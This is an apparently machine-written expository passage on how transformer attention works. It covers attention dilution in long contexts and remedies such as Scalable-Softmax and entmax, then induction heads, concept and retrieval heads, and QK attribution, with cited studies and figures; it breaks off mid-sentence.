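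Letting a model write out its reasoning before it answers doesn't reliably help it find a target in a long context. Bansal and colleagues point out that each generated token attends to the text through the same heads, and a head can pass on the target's content only in proportion to the weight it gives the target. They asked Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters to find a one-line bug in a code repository or a single error in a log of bank transactions. Accuracy fell sharply as the surrounding text grew. Written reasoning improved accuracy in short contexts but made little difference in the longest ones. Reasoning could still succeed in a long context, because each generated token has its own query, and if one of those queries matches the target well, later tokens can copy the information from that token.

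### Why bounded scores always lead to dilution

Veličković and colleagues prove that no fixed range of scores keeps a row peaked at every length. If all scores in a row lie between two constants, a and b, however long the row gets, and the temperature is θ, then every weight shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the row's length.

To prove it, take the weight on any position j. Its numerator is at most exp(b/θ). The denominator has n terms, each at least exp(a/θ), so it is at least n exp(a/θ). Dividing one by the other gives the upper bound, and exchanging a and b gives the lower one:

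(1/n) exp(−(b − a)/θ) ≤ A_ij ≤ (1/n) exp((b − a)/θ)

Both exponentials are constants, so only 1/n changes with context length. By the same lemma, an attention sink with a bounded score also loses its weight eventually.

Veličković and colleagues then prove a theorem about whole transformers, which says that the scores really are bounded under four conditions:

- The input vectors come from a finite set, such as the embeddings of a fixed vocabulary.
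- The model consists of continuous feed-forward layers and softmax attention layers.
- Attention is global, so the number of visible positions grows with the text.
- The temperature is above 0.

Under these conditions, for any ε above 0 there is a length beyond which every weight in every head is below ε. The proof starts with a finite set of vectors, which fits inside a closed, bounded region. A continuous layer maps such a region to another one, and an attention layer outputs weighted averages, which can't leave the convex hull of the values. Queries and keys at any depth therefore stay within regions that don't depend on n, so their dot products are bounded and the lemma applies. The result also holds with rotary embeddings, because rotating a query or key doesn't change its length.

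A penalty that grows with distance keeps a row peaked as the context grows, because it lets scores fall without limit. ALiBi, a positional scheme that subtracts such a penalty from each score, keeps the total weight of distant tokens small however many there are, but it also imposes a fixed bias toward nearby positions. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) found that a head with ALiBi could learn to copy the previous token, with about 0.97 accuracy at three times the longest training length. It failed to copy the token two places back.

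### How soon dilution matters

The theorem concerns a limit, and a model may never see a text long enough to come near it. What matters in practice is the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores, which averaged 5.69 in the Gemma 2B measurements described earlier. In the most favourable case, one token has the highest score and all the others have the lowest, so the weight formula with Δ = 5.69 gives the most that any token can receive:

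| Score spread in Gemma 2B | Maximum weight, 100 positions | Maximum weight, 4,000 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowest head (2.28) | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| Average (5.69) | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Widest head (14.78) | 1.00 | 0.998 |

A head with the average spread can't look up a single item in a text of 4,000 tokens, but the head with the widest spread could still give one token a weight of 0.9 among about 290,000 positions. Averages across heads are therefore a poor guide to whether a model can retrieve something. The spread may also widen in longer texts, since more tokens produce more extreme scores. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, note that for n independent, normally distributed scores, the expected range grows with the square root of ln n. That is slower than the ln n growth a row needs to stay peaked.

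To test the weight formula directly, Singh and colleagues trained a single head with rotary embeddings to copy the token a fixed number of places back. The training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens, and the test sequences had up to 48. The average attention weights peaked at the correct distance in every run and at every length, but the peak was lower in longer sequences. According to the formula, 1 divided by the target's weight should grow linearly with length, and straight lines fitted the measurements well (R² between 0.91 and 0.94). For a distance of three, the fitted line corresponds to competitors scoring about 4.6 points below the target, and to a target weight of 0.90 at 12 tokens and 0.69 at 48. When the head had to copy the previous token, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.83 over the same range.

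An otherwise similar head with a learned vector for each absolute position failed differently. Its accuracy dropped to about 0.07, close to chance (0.05), as soon as sequences exceeded 16 tokens. Training had never adjusted the vectors for later positions, so the head kept attending to a position within the range used in training. Longer contexts can lower a peak or leave it in the wrong place.

### Finding one document among thousands

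In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied dilution in a language model that has to find one document in a large collection. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, on collections of 256 documents. Each document had a random four-digit code, and the model had to answer a question with the relevant document's code. The largest test collection had 10,000 web passages, or about 950,000 tokens. For each of 400 questions, this collection contained the right document and 24 wrong ones that a search model had rated as close matches.

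The design rules out unfamiliar positions as a cause of failure. Position numbers restart at the beginning of each document, and the question always starts at position 300, so every distance also occurred in training. Tokens in a document attend only to their own document, while the question attends to the whole collection.

| Documents | Model names the right one | Its share of layer 19's attention output | Length of that output | Some head in layer 19 ranks it first |
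|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 0.91 | 47.5 | 98% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 0.19 | 43.0 | 51% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 0.06 | 36.9 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 30.3 | 8% |

The model determines the first digit of its answer at layer 19. Gollapudi and colleagues split that layer's attention output at the last prompt token into the part from the correct document and the part from everything else. The share in the table is the length of the correct document's part divided by the length of the whole output. It fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the whole output shrank by only about 36%.

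The heads therefore kept writing to the residual stream at close to full strength, but much more of what they wrote came from the wrong documents, whose share rose from 0.28 to 0.87. The first token of each document, which serves as a sink for many heads, absorbed little of the change, and its share rose from 0.21 to 0.35. These shares can add up to more than 1 because the parts point in different directions.

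The last column shows the share of questions for which at least one of the layer's 16 heads gave its highest score to a token in the right document. With 5,000 documents, this happened for 33% of questions, although the model named the right document for only 18.8%. With 10,000, the model almost never named the right document, but at least one head still ranked it first for 8% of questions, compared with about 0.16% if the heads ranked documents at random. But a correct ranking is of limited use to later layers, because they receive the weighted average, not the ranking.

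The larger number of documents alone explains less than half of the lost weight. In the six heads of layer 19 that did most of the retrieval, the right document had a weight of 0.82 in the smallest collection but only 0.0018 in the largest, a drop of 7.94 nats in log-odds. If all scores had stayed the same, twenty times as many documents would have lowered its log-odds by ln 20, or 3.00 nats. The other 4.94 nats came from a fall in the right document's score relative to the rest. Some of that may reflect closer matches among the added documents, since the smallest collection left out nearly all the near matches. But the right document's own highest score also fell, from 25.3 to 13.9. Its keys barely depend on the size of the collection, so the fall must come mainly from the query. Earlier layers build that query partly from what they copy out of the whole collection, which suggests that dilution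 in early layers impairs the lookup in later ones.

Larger collections also make the task itself harder. A conventional retriever based on the same Qwen model compares each document with the question separately, without a softmax over the collection at test time, and its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.2%. Only the remaining difference between 20.2% and 0.2% can be attributed to attention. Google's Gemini-3-flash, without any training on the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% and stayed within about 4 points of the conventional retriever at every size. Its decline is therefore weak evidence of dilution, and outsiders can't inspect its attention weights. Gollapudi and colleagues also trained a second small model, based on SmolLM2-360M, which showed the same internal pattern, with the right document's share of the output falling from 0.64 to 0.00.

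### Widening the gaps in longer rows

If the necessary gap grows with ln n, multiplying the scores by ln n should compensate. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, arrived at this rule by experiment. A model with 162 million parameters learned a separate multiplier for each row length up to 1,024, and after training the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. Scalable-Softmax builds the curve into the weights:

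A_ij = exp(c ln(n) s_ij) / Σ_k exp(c ln(n) s_ik)

Here c is a number that each head learns. Because exp(c ln(n) s) equals n^(cs), a target that leads n − 1 equal competitors by Δ now has a weight of

1 / (1 + (n − 1) n^(−cΔ))

For large n this approaches 1 if Δ is greater than 1/c, and 0 if it is smaller. With c = 0.43, a value that Nakanishi uses as an example, the dividing line is a gap of about 2.3:

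| Positions | Gap 5, softmax | Gap 5, Scalable-Softmax | Gap 2, softmax | Gap 2, Scalable-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.995 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.007 | 0.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.00001 | 0.13 |

A head can still average over many positions if it gives them similar scores, since multiplying equal scores by the same number leaves the row uniform.

In Nakanishi's retrieval test, models had to recall a seven-digit number from somewhere in a long text. Both models had the same adjustment to their rotary embeddings, but the standard one failed beyond short contexts, while the one with Scalable-Softmax often succeeded at about ten times its training length. Switching an already trained model to Scalable-Softmax gave only part of the benefit. In Gollapudi and colleagues' document task, Scalable-Softmax raised accuracy with 10,000 documents from 0.2%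 to 16.5%. The weight on the right document became eleven times higher but was still only 0.019, because the scores of the wrong documents had risen too.

Veličković and colleagues propose adaptive temperature, which depends on the entropy of the row instead of its length. If a row is diffuse, a fitted formula lowers the temperature, and the head computes the softmax again. On their task of finding the largest item in a set, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% for sets of 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% for sets of 16,384. The gains are small partly because a lower temperature can't change which item has the highest score. In large sets, the highest-scoring item was often the wrong one, and a temperature of 0 would have put all the weight on it.

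Bansal and colleagues try to improve the attention scores themselves. Their method adjusts W_Q with a few training steps on the input text and leaves the stored keys and values fixed. On parts of two long-context benchmarks, it raised Qwen3-4B's average results by 12.6 and 14.1 percentage points.

The learned constant in the softmax denominator, described earlier as an alternative to sinks, only raised accuracy in the document task from 0.2% to 2.5% with 10,000 documents. Gollapudi and colleagues explain that adding exp(b) to the usual denominator Z multiplies every weight in the row by Z / (Z + exp(b)). The weights on the right and wrong documents shrink by the same factor, so the head writes less without becoming more accurate. They used the constant only during training, and using it during the test as well made almost no difference.

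### Removing competitors

Another approach is to give most positions a weight of exactly 0. Top-k selection keeps the k highest scores in a row and applies the softmax only to those. k then replaces n in the weight formula, so a selected target keeps its weight however long the text becomes. But k is the same for every query, whether the answer depends on one token or a hundred. *DashAttention* (Huang, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) adds that no gradient passes through the selection, so training gives the model no direct signal about which blocks of text it should have selected.

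Gollapudi and colleagues used top-k selection to test their diagnosis. At layer 16 the model scored all the documents, and from layer 17 on it could attend only to the best 256, the number it had seen in training. The right document survived this cut for 96% of questions. The results with the largest collection of each kind are close to those of the conventional retriever:

| Method | Web passages | Wikipedia questions (NQ) | Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) |
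|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Learned constant | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 16.5% | 30.3% | 56.8% |
| Best 256 documents | 18.8% | 34.6% | 78.5% |
| Both of the last two | 20.5% | 34.3% | 72.5% |
| Conventional retriever | 20.2% | 39.6% | 79.5% |

Entmax decides from the scores how many positions to keep. For a parameter α above 1, it defines the weights as

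A_ij = max(0, (α − 1) s_ij − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

The threshold τ is the number that makes the row sum to 1. As α approaches 1, entmax turns into softmax. With α = 1.5, a common choice, the weight is max(0, s_ij/2 − τ)². In the toy row, τ is 1, so "Sally" gets (4/2 − 1)² = 1 and all the other tokens get 0. Adding a million tokens with scores of 2 or less would not change these weights, so a lead of 2 is enough for a weight of 1 at any length, whereas under softmax the lead has to keep growing.

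This can make rows too sparse, because scores spread further apart in long texts and tokens that matter may fall below the threshold. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a + β(ln n)^γ, where each head computes β and γ from the residual stream at the query position. A negative γ makes the row less sparse as the text grows. They compared the methods on a recall task with models trained on 64 tokens, and on finding a number in a longer text with models of 420 million parameters trained on 2,048 tokens:

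| Method | Recall, 256 times training length | Recall, 1,024 times | Finding a number, 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Top 32 positions | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Scalable-Softmax | 90.6% | 26.7% | 75.2% |
| Entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| Entmax with adaptive scaling | 99.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% |

Plain entmax did worse than softmax at 256 times the training length, so exact zeros aren't enough without scaling. The ranking also depends on the task. Scalable-Softmax was best at copying long sequences, top-k beat softmax at reversing them, and no method could sort sequences eight times longer than those in training. In all these models, half the heads had a distance penalty and the other half had no positional information, which helped every method, including softmax.

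### A stable row in the wrong place

Limiting the number of competitors keeps a row peaked, but the model still has to choose the right ones. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 345 million parameters on contexts of about 8,000 tokens and tested them on much longer ones. Four of the models used the same positional encoding, a version of rotary embeddings without the slow rotations, but different attention mechanisms. One used ordinary full attention, and the other three selected blocks of text. DashAttention selects blocks with entmax, while NSA and HiLS select a fixed number of them.

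| Attention | Entropy change, 8K to 64K tokens (nats) | Evidence in top eight blocks, 8K → 64K | Finds one item at 8K | At 32K | At 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2.64 | – | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Full, scores scaled with length | 1.31 | – | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| DashAttention | 1.38 | 90% → 14% | 85% | 13% | 0% |
| NSA | 0.31 | 84% → 34% | 89% | 25% | 9% |
| HiLS | 0.20 | 97% → 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

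NSA's entropy was nearly as stable as HiLS's, yet NSA lost most of its accuracy by 32,000 tokens. It still attended to about as many tokens, but they were increasingly the wrong ones. The evidence column shows how often the block with the answer ranked among the top eight in at least one layer. Even at 8,000 tokens, where NSA answered 89% of questions correctly, it ranked that block first only 29% of the time, so ranking it near the top seems to be enough.

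For full attention, dilution was a large part of the problem. Hu and colleagues multiplied the queries beyond position 8,192 by a factor that grows slowly with the logarithm of the position, without retraining the model. This halved the change in entropy and raised accuracy at 128,000 tokens from 0% to 98%. On a harder task, which requires following a chain of variable assignments, the scaling raised accuracy only to 6%. DashAttention had almost the same change in entropy as the scaled full attention, but it found nothing at 128,000 tokens on the first task.

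Position encoding can cause a separate failure. When Hu and colleagues gave HiLS ordinary rotary embeddings, accuracy fell from 100% at 8,000 tokens to 0% at 16,000, because the slow rotations reached angles that never occurred in training. YaRN, a method that rescales the rotations and slightly sharpens the scores, restored accuracy to 100% without retraining.

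## How do two heads together find and copy a repeated token?

Concentrating attention on one token is useful only if it is the right token, and researchers best understand how a head finds that token when a text repeats itself. If a text contains "blue cup" and later reaches "blue" again, "cup" is a good guess for the next token. An induction head makes this guess by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying the token that followed it. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends from each position to the one before it and copies the identity of the earlier token into the later position.

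### The two rows

The example sequence is "blue cup red pen blue", with BOS in front. In the first layer, the previous-token head computes this row at "cup", which can attend to three positions:

| Key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0 | 0.007 |
| blue | 5 | 0.976 |
| cup | 1 | 0.018 |

The head's OV circuit then adds a vector meaning "preceded by blue" to the residual stream at "cup". The stream there still holds the token "cup" as well, in other directions. The head does the same at every position:

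| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BOS | – |
| 2 | blue | preceded by BOS |
| 3 | cup | preceded by blue |
| 4 | red | preceded by cup |
| 5 | pen | preceded by red |
| 6 | blue | preceded by pen |

In the second layer, the induction head builds its keys from the right-hand column and its query from the current token. The query at the last "blue" represents "blue", and only the key at "cup" matches it. BOS has a fairly high score because it serves as a sink:

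| Key | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| BOS | 4 | 0.047 |
| blue | 0 | 0.001 |
| cup | 7 | 0.949 |
| red | 0 | 0.001 |
| pen | 0 | 0.001 |
| blue | 0 | 0.001 |

The induction head's OV circuit copies the token itself, without the "preceded by" information. If full weight on "cup" would raise the logit of "cup" by 5, a weight of 0.949 raises it by 4.745. This multiplies the probability of "cup" by about 115 relative to any token whose logit hasn't changed. Once the text continues with "cup", the next query matches the key at "red", so the same two heads can repeat a whole passage.

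### Composition through the key and the query

Elhage and colleagues use the term composition for one head's use of what an earlier head wrote. The induction head above composes through its key. Write e_j for the embedding of token j, A^prev for the previous-token head's weights and W_prev for its OV matrix. If we set aside the normalising step and any first-layer output in the query, the induction head's score has two parts:

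s_ij = (W_Q e_i) · (W_K e_j) / √d + Σ_k A^prev_jk (W_Q e_i) · (W_K W_prev e_k) / √d

The first part compares the current token with the token at position j. The second part, which dominates in an induction head, compares the current token with the token before position j.

The second head's scores scale with the first head's weights. Suppose a perfect match between "blue" and "preceded by blue" scores 7.2. With a weight of 0.976 in the first layer, "cup" gets a score of 7.0. If the previous-token head had put only 0.5 on "blue" and the rest on BOS, the score would be 3.6, and the induction head would give "cup" a weight of 0.38 and BOS 0.57. Spreading attention more widely in the first layer can therefore keep the second layer from focusing sharply on one token.

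A head can also compose through its query. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. In the example, an earlier head would attend from the last "blue" to the first one and copy its position vector, "position 2". The induction head's W_Q would turn this into a query for "position 3", which matches the position vector at "cup". This route isn't available in models that keep positional information out of the residual stream, such as those with rotary embeddings. Both routes produce the same row of attention weights in the induction head, so its heat map can't distinguish them. Heads can also compose through the value, as discussed later.

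### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, a score can depend only on the two tokens involved and their positions. The score of "cup" can't depend on whether "blue" or "green" came before it, because no earlier head has written that information at "cup".

The token to copy is the one that followed the first "blue", which is "cup" in "blue cup red pen blue" and "red" in "blue red cup pen blue". Without positional information, the last "blue" can attend to the same tokens in both texts, so a one-layer model makes the same prediction for both. Positional information helps only if the repetition always occurs at the same distance. A head that attends three places back finds "cup" in the first text, but misses it if another word is added before the last "blue".

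One-layer models can still copy with the skip-trigrams described earlier, but these rely on learned associations about which tokens can plausibly follow others. The head that completed "R" with "alph" after an earlier " Ralph" came close to induction. It worked in one layer because the single token " Ralph" contained both halves of the pattern.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that a one-layer model can perform the task if its residual stream is exponentially wider. In practice, induction takes at least two layers.

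### Evidence from a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, several second-layer heads attended to earlier instances of the token that would come next, as in the names "Dursley" and "Potters". But a head could also produce that pattern by learning which tokens often occur together.

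To rule this out, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary language statistics don't help on such text, yet the heads still attended to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one. When a token had no earlier occurrence, the heads attended to the first token and copied almost nothing. The example head does the same if we replace the first "blue" with "green". The score of "cup" falls to 0, and the weight on BOS rises from 0.05 to 0.92.

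The weights of the model gave separate evidence. The mechanism requires two matrices that map tokens to themselves:

- copying: W_U W_O W_V W_E
- matching: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_prev W_E

The first matrix is the full OV matrix from earlier. Each entry of the second gives the effect on the attention score when one token is the current token and the other comes right before the attended position. If a head matches identical tokens, the second matrix should have large, positive diagonal entries and mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices.

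Elhage and colleagues considered whether this was circular, since they had first noticed these heads by their strong composition with the previous-token head. But strong composition could equally have produced negative eigenvalues, and it gives no information about the copying matrix.

A later correction to the measure of composition left the link to the previous-token head in place, but showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. These two heads can match more than one preceding token, which helps when "blue" has occurred several times with different continuations.

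### The link to in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues turned the random-token test into a prefix-matching score. For s random tokens followed by the same tokens again, a common version of the score is

(1 / (s − 1)) Σ_i A_(s+i, i+1), with i running from 1 to s − 1

Row s + i corresponds to the second copy of token i, and column i + 1 corresponds to the token that followed the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found top scores of 0.87 to 0.98 in eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

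Olsson and colleagues followed induction heads through the training of 34 models. They measured in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using earlier text, as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, this difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, as a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change caused a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models didn't form induction heads or show the improvement.

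To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the keys so that a single layer could do induction:

new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Here α is a learned number for each head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. Each key contains part of the previous token's key, so a previous-token head is unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, deleting induction heads removed almost all in-context learning by this measure. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their large models, and described the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as correlational.

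Later experiments support the role of induction heads in copying but weaken the broader claim. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with one billion parameters each. One was trained normally. The other had little incentive to copy, because its loss skipped every token that it could have predicted by finding an earlier matching pair of tokens. These tokens made up 31.7% of the training data. After 5,000 steps, the normal model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. When the loss instead skipped the same number of randomly chosen tokens, accuracy was 93.5%.

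The altered model nevertheless learned to do tasks whose answers aren't in the prompt, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Its average accuracy on 34 such tasks was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. Some prompts happened to contain the correct answer in another example. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those examples, the altered model scored 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, so part of the normal model's success had come from copying.

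Their results also show that the older measure pointed to induction heads because it mostly tracked copying. That measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, rose suddenly in the normal model, but not when they left out tokens that copying could predict. The altered model still developed some weak induction heads, so the experiment doesn't show that in-context learning can happen entirely without them.

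Function-vector heads seem more important than induction heads for learning a task from examples. Their output represents the task itself, such as giving a word's opposite. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared the two groups and found, in deletion experiments, that this learning depended mainly on function-vector heads. The groups overlapped little, though function-vector heads tended to have relatively high induction scores.

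Even for plain copying, no single head or circuit is indispensable. In *Reading Without a Reader*, deleting the strongest induction head clearly impaired copying in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but had little or no significant effect in the GPT-2 family. Deleting the MLP in the same layer impaired copying by at least a comparable amount. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 copying circuits from five Pythia models by removing connections that hardly affected the output, using tokens of different frequencies and repeating each search. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on tokens of any frequency. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. "The induction circuit" is therefore better understood as a computation that a model can carry out through many overlapping sets of connections.

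### How copying arises in training

Repetition in the training data helps induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues varied how many passages contained repeated pairs of tokens and found that more repetition led to stronger heads but didn't significantly change when they appeared. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repetitions.

The timing depended on the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context length C. The number of training tokens at which the heads began to form was approximately

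N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

With contexts of 1,024 tokens, the formula predicts 46 million tokens, or about 2,800 updates, for a batch of 16, and 407 million tokens but only about 780 updates for a batch of 512. Predictions and observations correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. But the constants may not apply to every training setup. For the batch and context sizes that Olsson and colleagues used, the formula predicts about 0.4 billion tokens, well before the period they observed.

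Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, explain mathematically why copying can appear suddenly. Their theory covers the first half of the mechanism, the previous-token head. They study a model with one attention head and no causal mask. It reads L random tokens from a vocabulary of size V and must output the preceding token at every position, except the first, where it must output the last token. They use a Bayesian approach to calculate the most probable attention matrix, given P training sequences and a prior that favours small weights, rather than following training step by step.

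The symmetry of the task reduces each softmax row to a mixture of a uniform row and a perfect copying row. If c is the share of copying, the weights are

previous token: c + (1 − c)/L

every other token: (1 − c)/L

With 25 tokens and c = 0.8, the previous token has an attention weight of 0.808 and each of the others has 0.008. The most probable value of c balances a penalty against a reward for accurate outputs. The penalty is proportional to the square of the gap between the previous token's score and the other scores, since larger gaps require larger model weights. The reward grows with P.

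With little data, the best solution is a nearly uniform row. As the number of training sequences, P, increases, a row that copies also becomes a good solution, but the solutions between the two are worse than either. In Lavie and colleagues' experiment, the copying solution became better than the uniform one at about 300 training sequences, so the best row jumped from one to the other and the loss dropped abruptly. Physicists call such a jump a first-order phase transition; the freezing of water is an example. Models that Lavie and colleagues trained with Adam, a standard optimiser, closely followed the theory.

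Linear attention learns the same task more gradually. It uses the scores divided by L as weights, so the weights don't have to sum to 1. When all scores are 0, a softmax head already averages the tokens, but a linear head outputs zero and must first learn to average. In the experiments, the linear head began to average at about 100 sequences, and the uniform part of its attention grew continuously from zero, which is a second-order phase transition. Copying then gradually replaced averaging. For long sequences, the amount of data needed to learn copying grows as L (ln L)² with softmax and as L^1.5 V^0.5 with linear attention.

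The theory describes a jump as the amount of data increases, not as training proceeds, and it leaves out the second head and the uneven statistics of language. It doesn't derive the sudden change that Olsson and colleagues saw, but it makes that change less surprising. Lavie and colleagues also conclude that nothing observable gives advance warning of the jump. This is compatible with Aoyama and colleagues' formula, which predicts the timing from other training runs, not from early signs in the same run.

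### Fuzzy matching

An induction head doesn't have to match identical tokens. Olsson and colleagues found heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that passed the random-token test but also matched on meaning:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

When a sentence was repeated in another language, the translation head attended to the earlier counterpart of the word that should come next. Its copying score was low, perhaps because later layers still have to translate what it copies. The researchers tested the pattern-matching head on lines of two words followed by a number that labelled the type of line. At "January bird", it attended mainly to the label of "April fish", which is also a month and an animal, rather than the label of "grey bird". On similar problems, about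 65% of its attention weight went to correct labels.

Luger and colleagues examined a fuzzy induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhymes. In one poem, the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't occurred before. They broke the attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to interpretable properties. The largest contribution came from a query feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and a key feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The fuzzy matching happened entirely in the QK circuit, and the OV circuit copied the line break just as a literal induction head would.

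The mechanism is the same as in the cup example, except that "preceded by an 'ee' sound" replaces "preceded by blue". Other heads in the model matched words with their opposites or translations, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Literal induction heads were common in early layers and fuzzier ones in middle layers, where the residual stream holds more than token identities. Scores based on repeated tokens can miss this fuzzier matching because they count only exact matches.

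### Copying whole words

A head can also be flexible in what it copies. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) looked for heads that copy multi-token words whole. Such heads could explain how a model translates "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", where copying one token at a time wouldn't work because the two have different numbers of tokens.

Feucht and colleagues used a passage of random tokens that ends in a word such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing", followed by the same random tokens again. They recorded a head's output at the last random token, just before the word should reappear, and inserted it into a run on a passage whose first half was unrelated. They then supplied "w" and measured the increase in the probability of "ax". Copying only the next token should not directly raise the probability of the one after it, so an increase suggests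 that the head passed on the whole word. They call heads that produce a large increase concept induction heads. For ordinary token induction heads, they used random tokens throughout and measured the probability of the next token.

When the text is about to repeat "windowpane", token heads attend to the word's first token, while concept heads attend to its last token, where earlier layers have gathered information about the whole word. In Llama-2-7B, concept-copying scores correlated with attention to the last token (0.44), and token-copying scores correlated with attention to the next token (0.63).

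To separate the functions of token heads and concept heads, Feucht and colleagues replaced each group's outputs with averages and had the model continue lists of words. Without its token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate and give synonyms. Without its concept heads, it did worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense equally well. It could copy English words with either group removed, since the other was enough. Two other models behaved similarly, but the results of removing token heads from Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

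Removing 32 token heads also made Llama-2-7B paraphrase sentences instead of copying them word for word. For example, it replaced "in many cases have caught myself" with "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a loop in a program in a more compact form with the same meaning.

Concept heads seem to copy information that isn't specific to any one language. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 such heads while Llama-2-7B translated a word from Spanish to Italian, then inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model produced the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the model's answer but not its meaning.

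### Retrieval heads

Answering a question about a long document also involves copying, but the question may share few words with the passage that contains the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, searched for the heads responsible. They placed a sentence, the "needle", somewhere in unrelated text of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and asked a question about it. A head copies a needle token if its largest weight falls on that token at the moment when the model generates the same token. Its retrieval score is

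number of needle tokens the head copies / number of tokens in the needle

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the scores over about 600 tests per model and called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. In models from four families, only 3 to 6% of heads passed this threshold, and 45 to 73% scored exactly 0. The retrieval heads mostly stayed the same after further training for chat or longer contexts. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a paper on improving long-context models by optimising these heads, uses essentially the same score.

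The score has two weaknesses. It depends only on which position has the largest weight, so a weight of 0.05 can count as much as one of 0.95. It also doesn't distinguish finding the needle from continuing it. Once the model has produced the needle's first few tokens, an ordinary induction head can find the next one by matching the most recent one, so it also scores high.

Disabling the heads gives stronger evidence that they matter. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Disabling random heads had much less effect. With only the strongest heads disabled, the models typically recovered part of the needle, such as the advice to eat a sandwich but not the park to eat it in. With more heads disabled, they increasingly made up fluent but false answers. When models with no heads disabled made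 up an answer, their retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, as an induction head does when it finds no match.

In Mistral-7B, disabling retrieval heads also reduced performance on questions about recent news articles, but hardly affected questions the model answered directly from what it had learned in training. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, disabling the heads reduced performance considerably, even on some of the same benchmarks, because each step had to draw on the question and the steps before it.

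## Why does a head attend to one position and not another?

Researchers can use repeated random tokens to show what an induction head matches, but most heads have no test this simple. A heat map shows that a head attends from one word to another, but not which of the many properties at those two positions produced the match. To find out, researchers split the attention score into separate contributions.

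### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues call their way of doing this QK attribution. With W_QK short for W_Qᵀ W_K, the attention score is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d

The score is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the vector at the query position if we hold the vector at the key position fixed, and vice versa. If each vector is a sum of parts, the score is a sum over pairs of parts, one from each vector, just as (a + b)(c + d) multiplies out to four products.

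A sparse autoencoder supplies the parts. This is a separate network that learns a long list of features and approximates each residual stream vector by adding up the few that are active:

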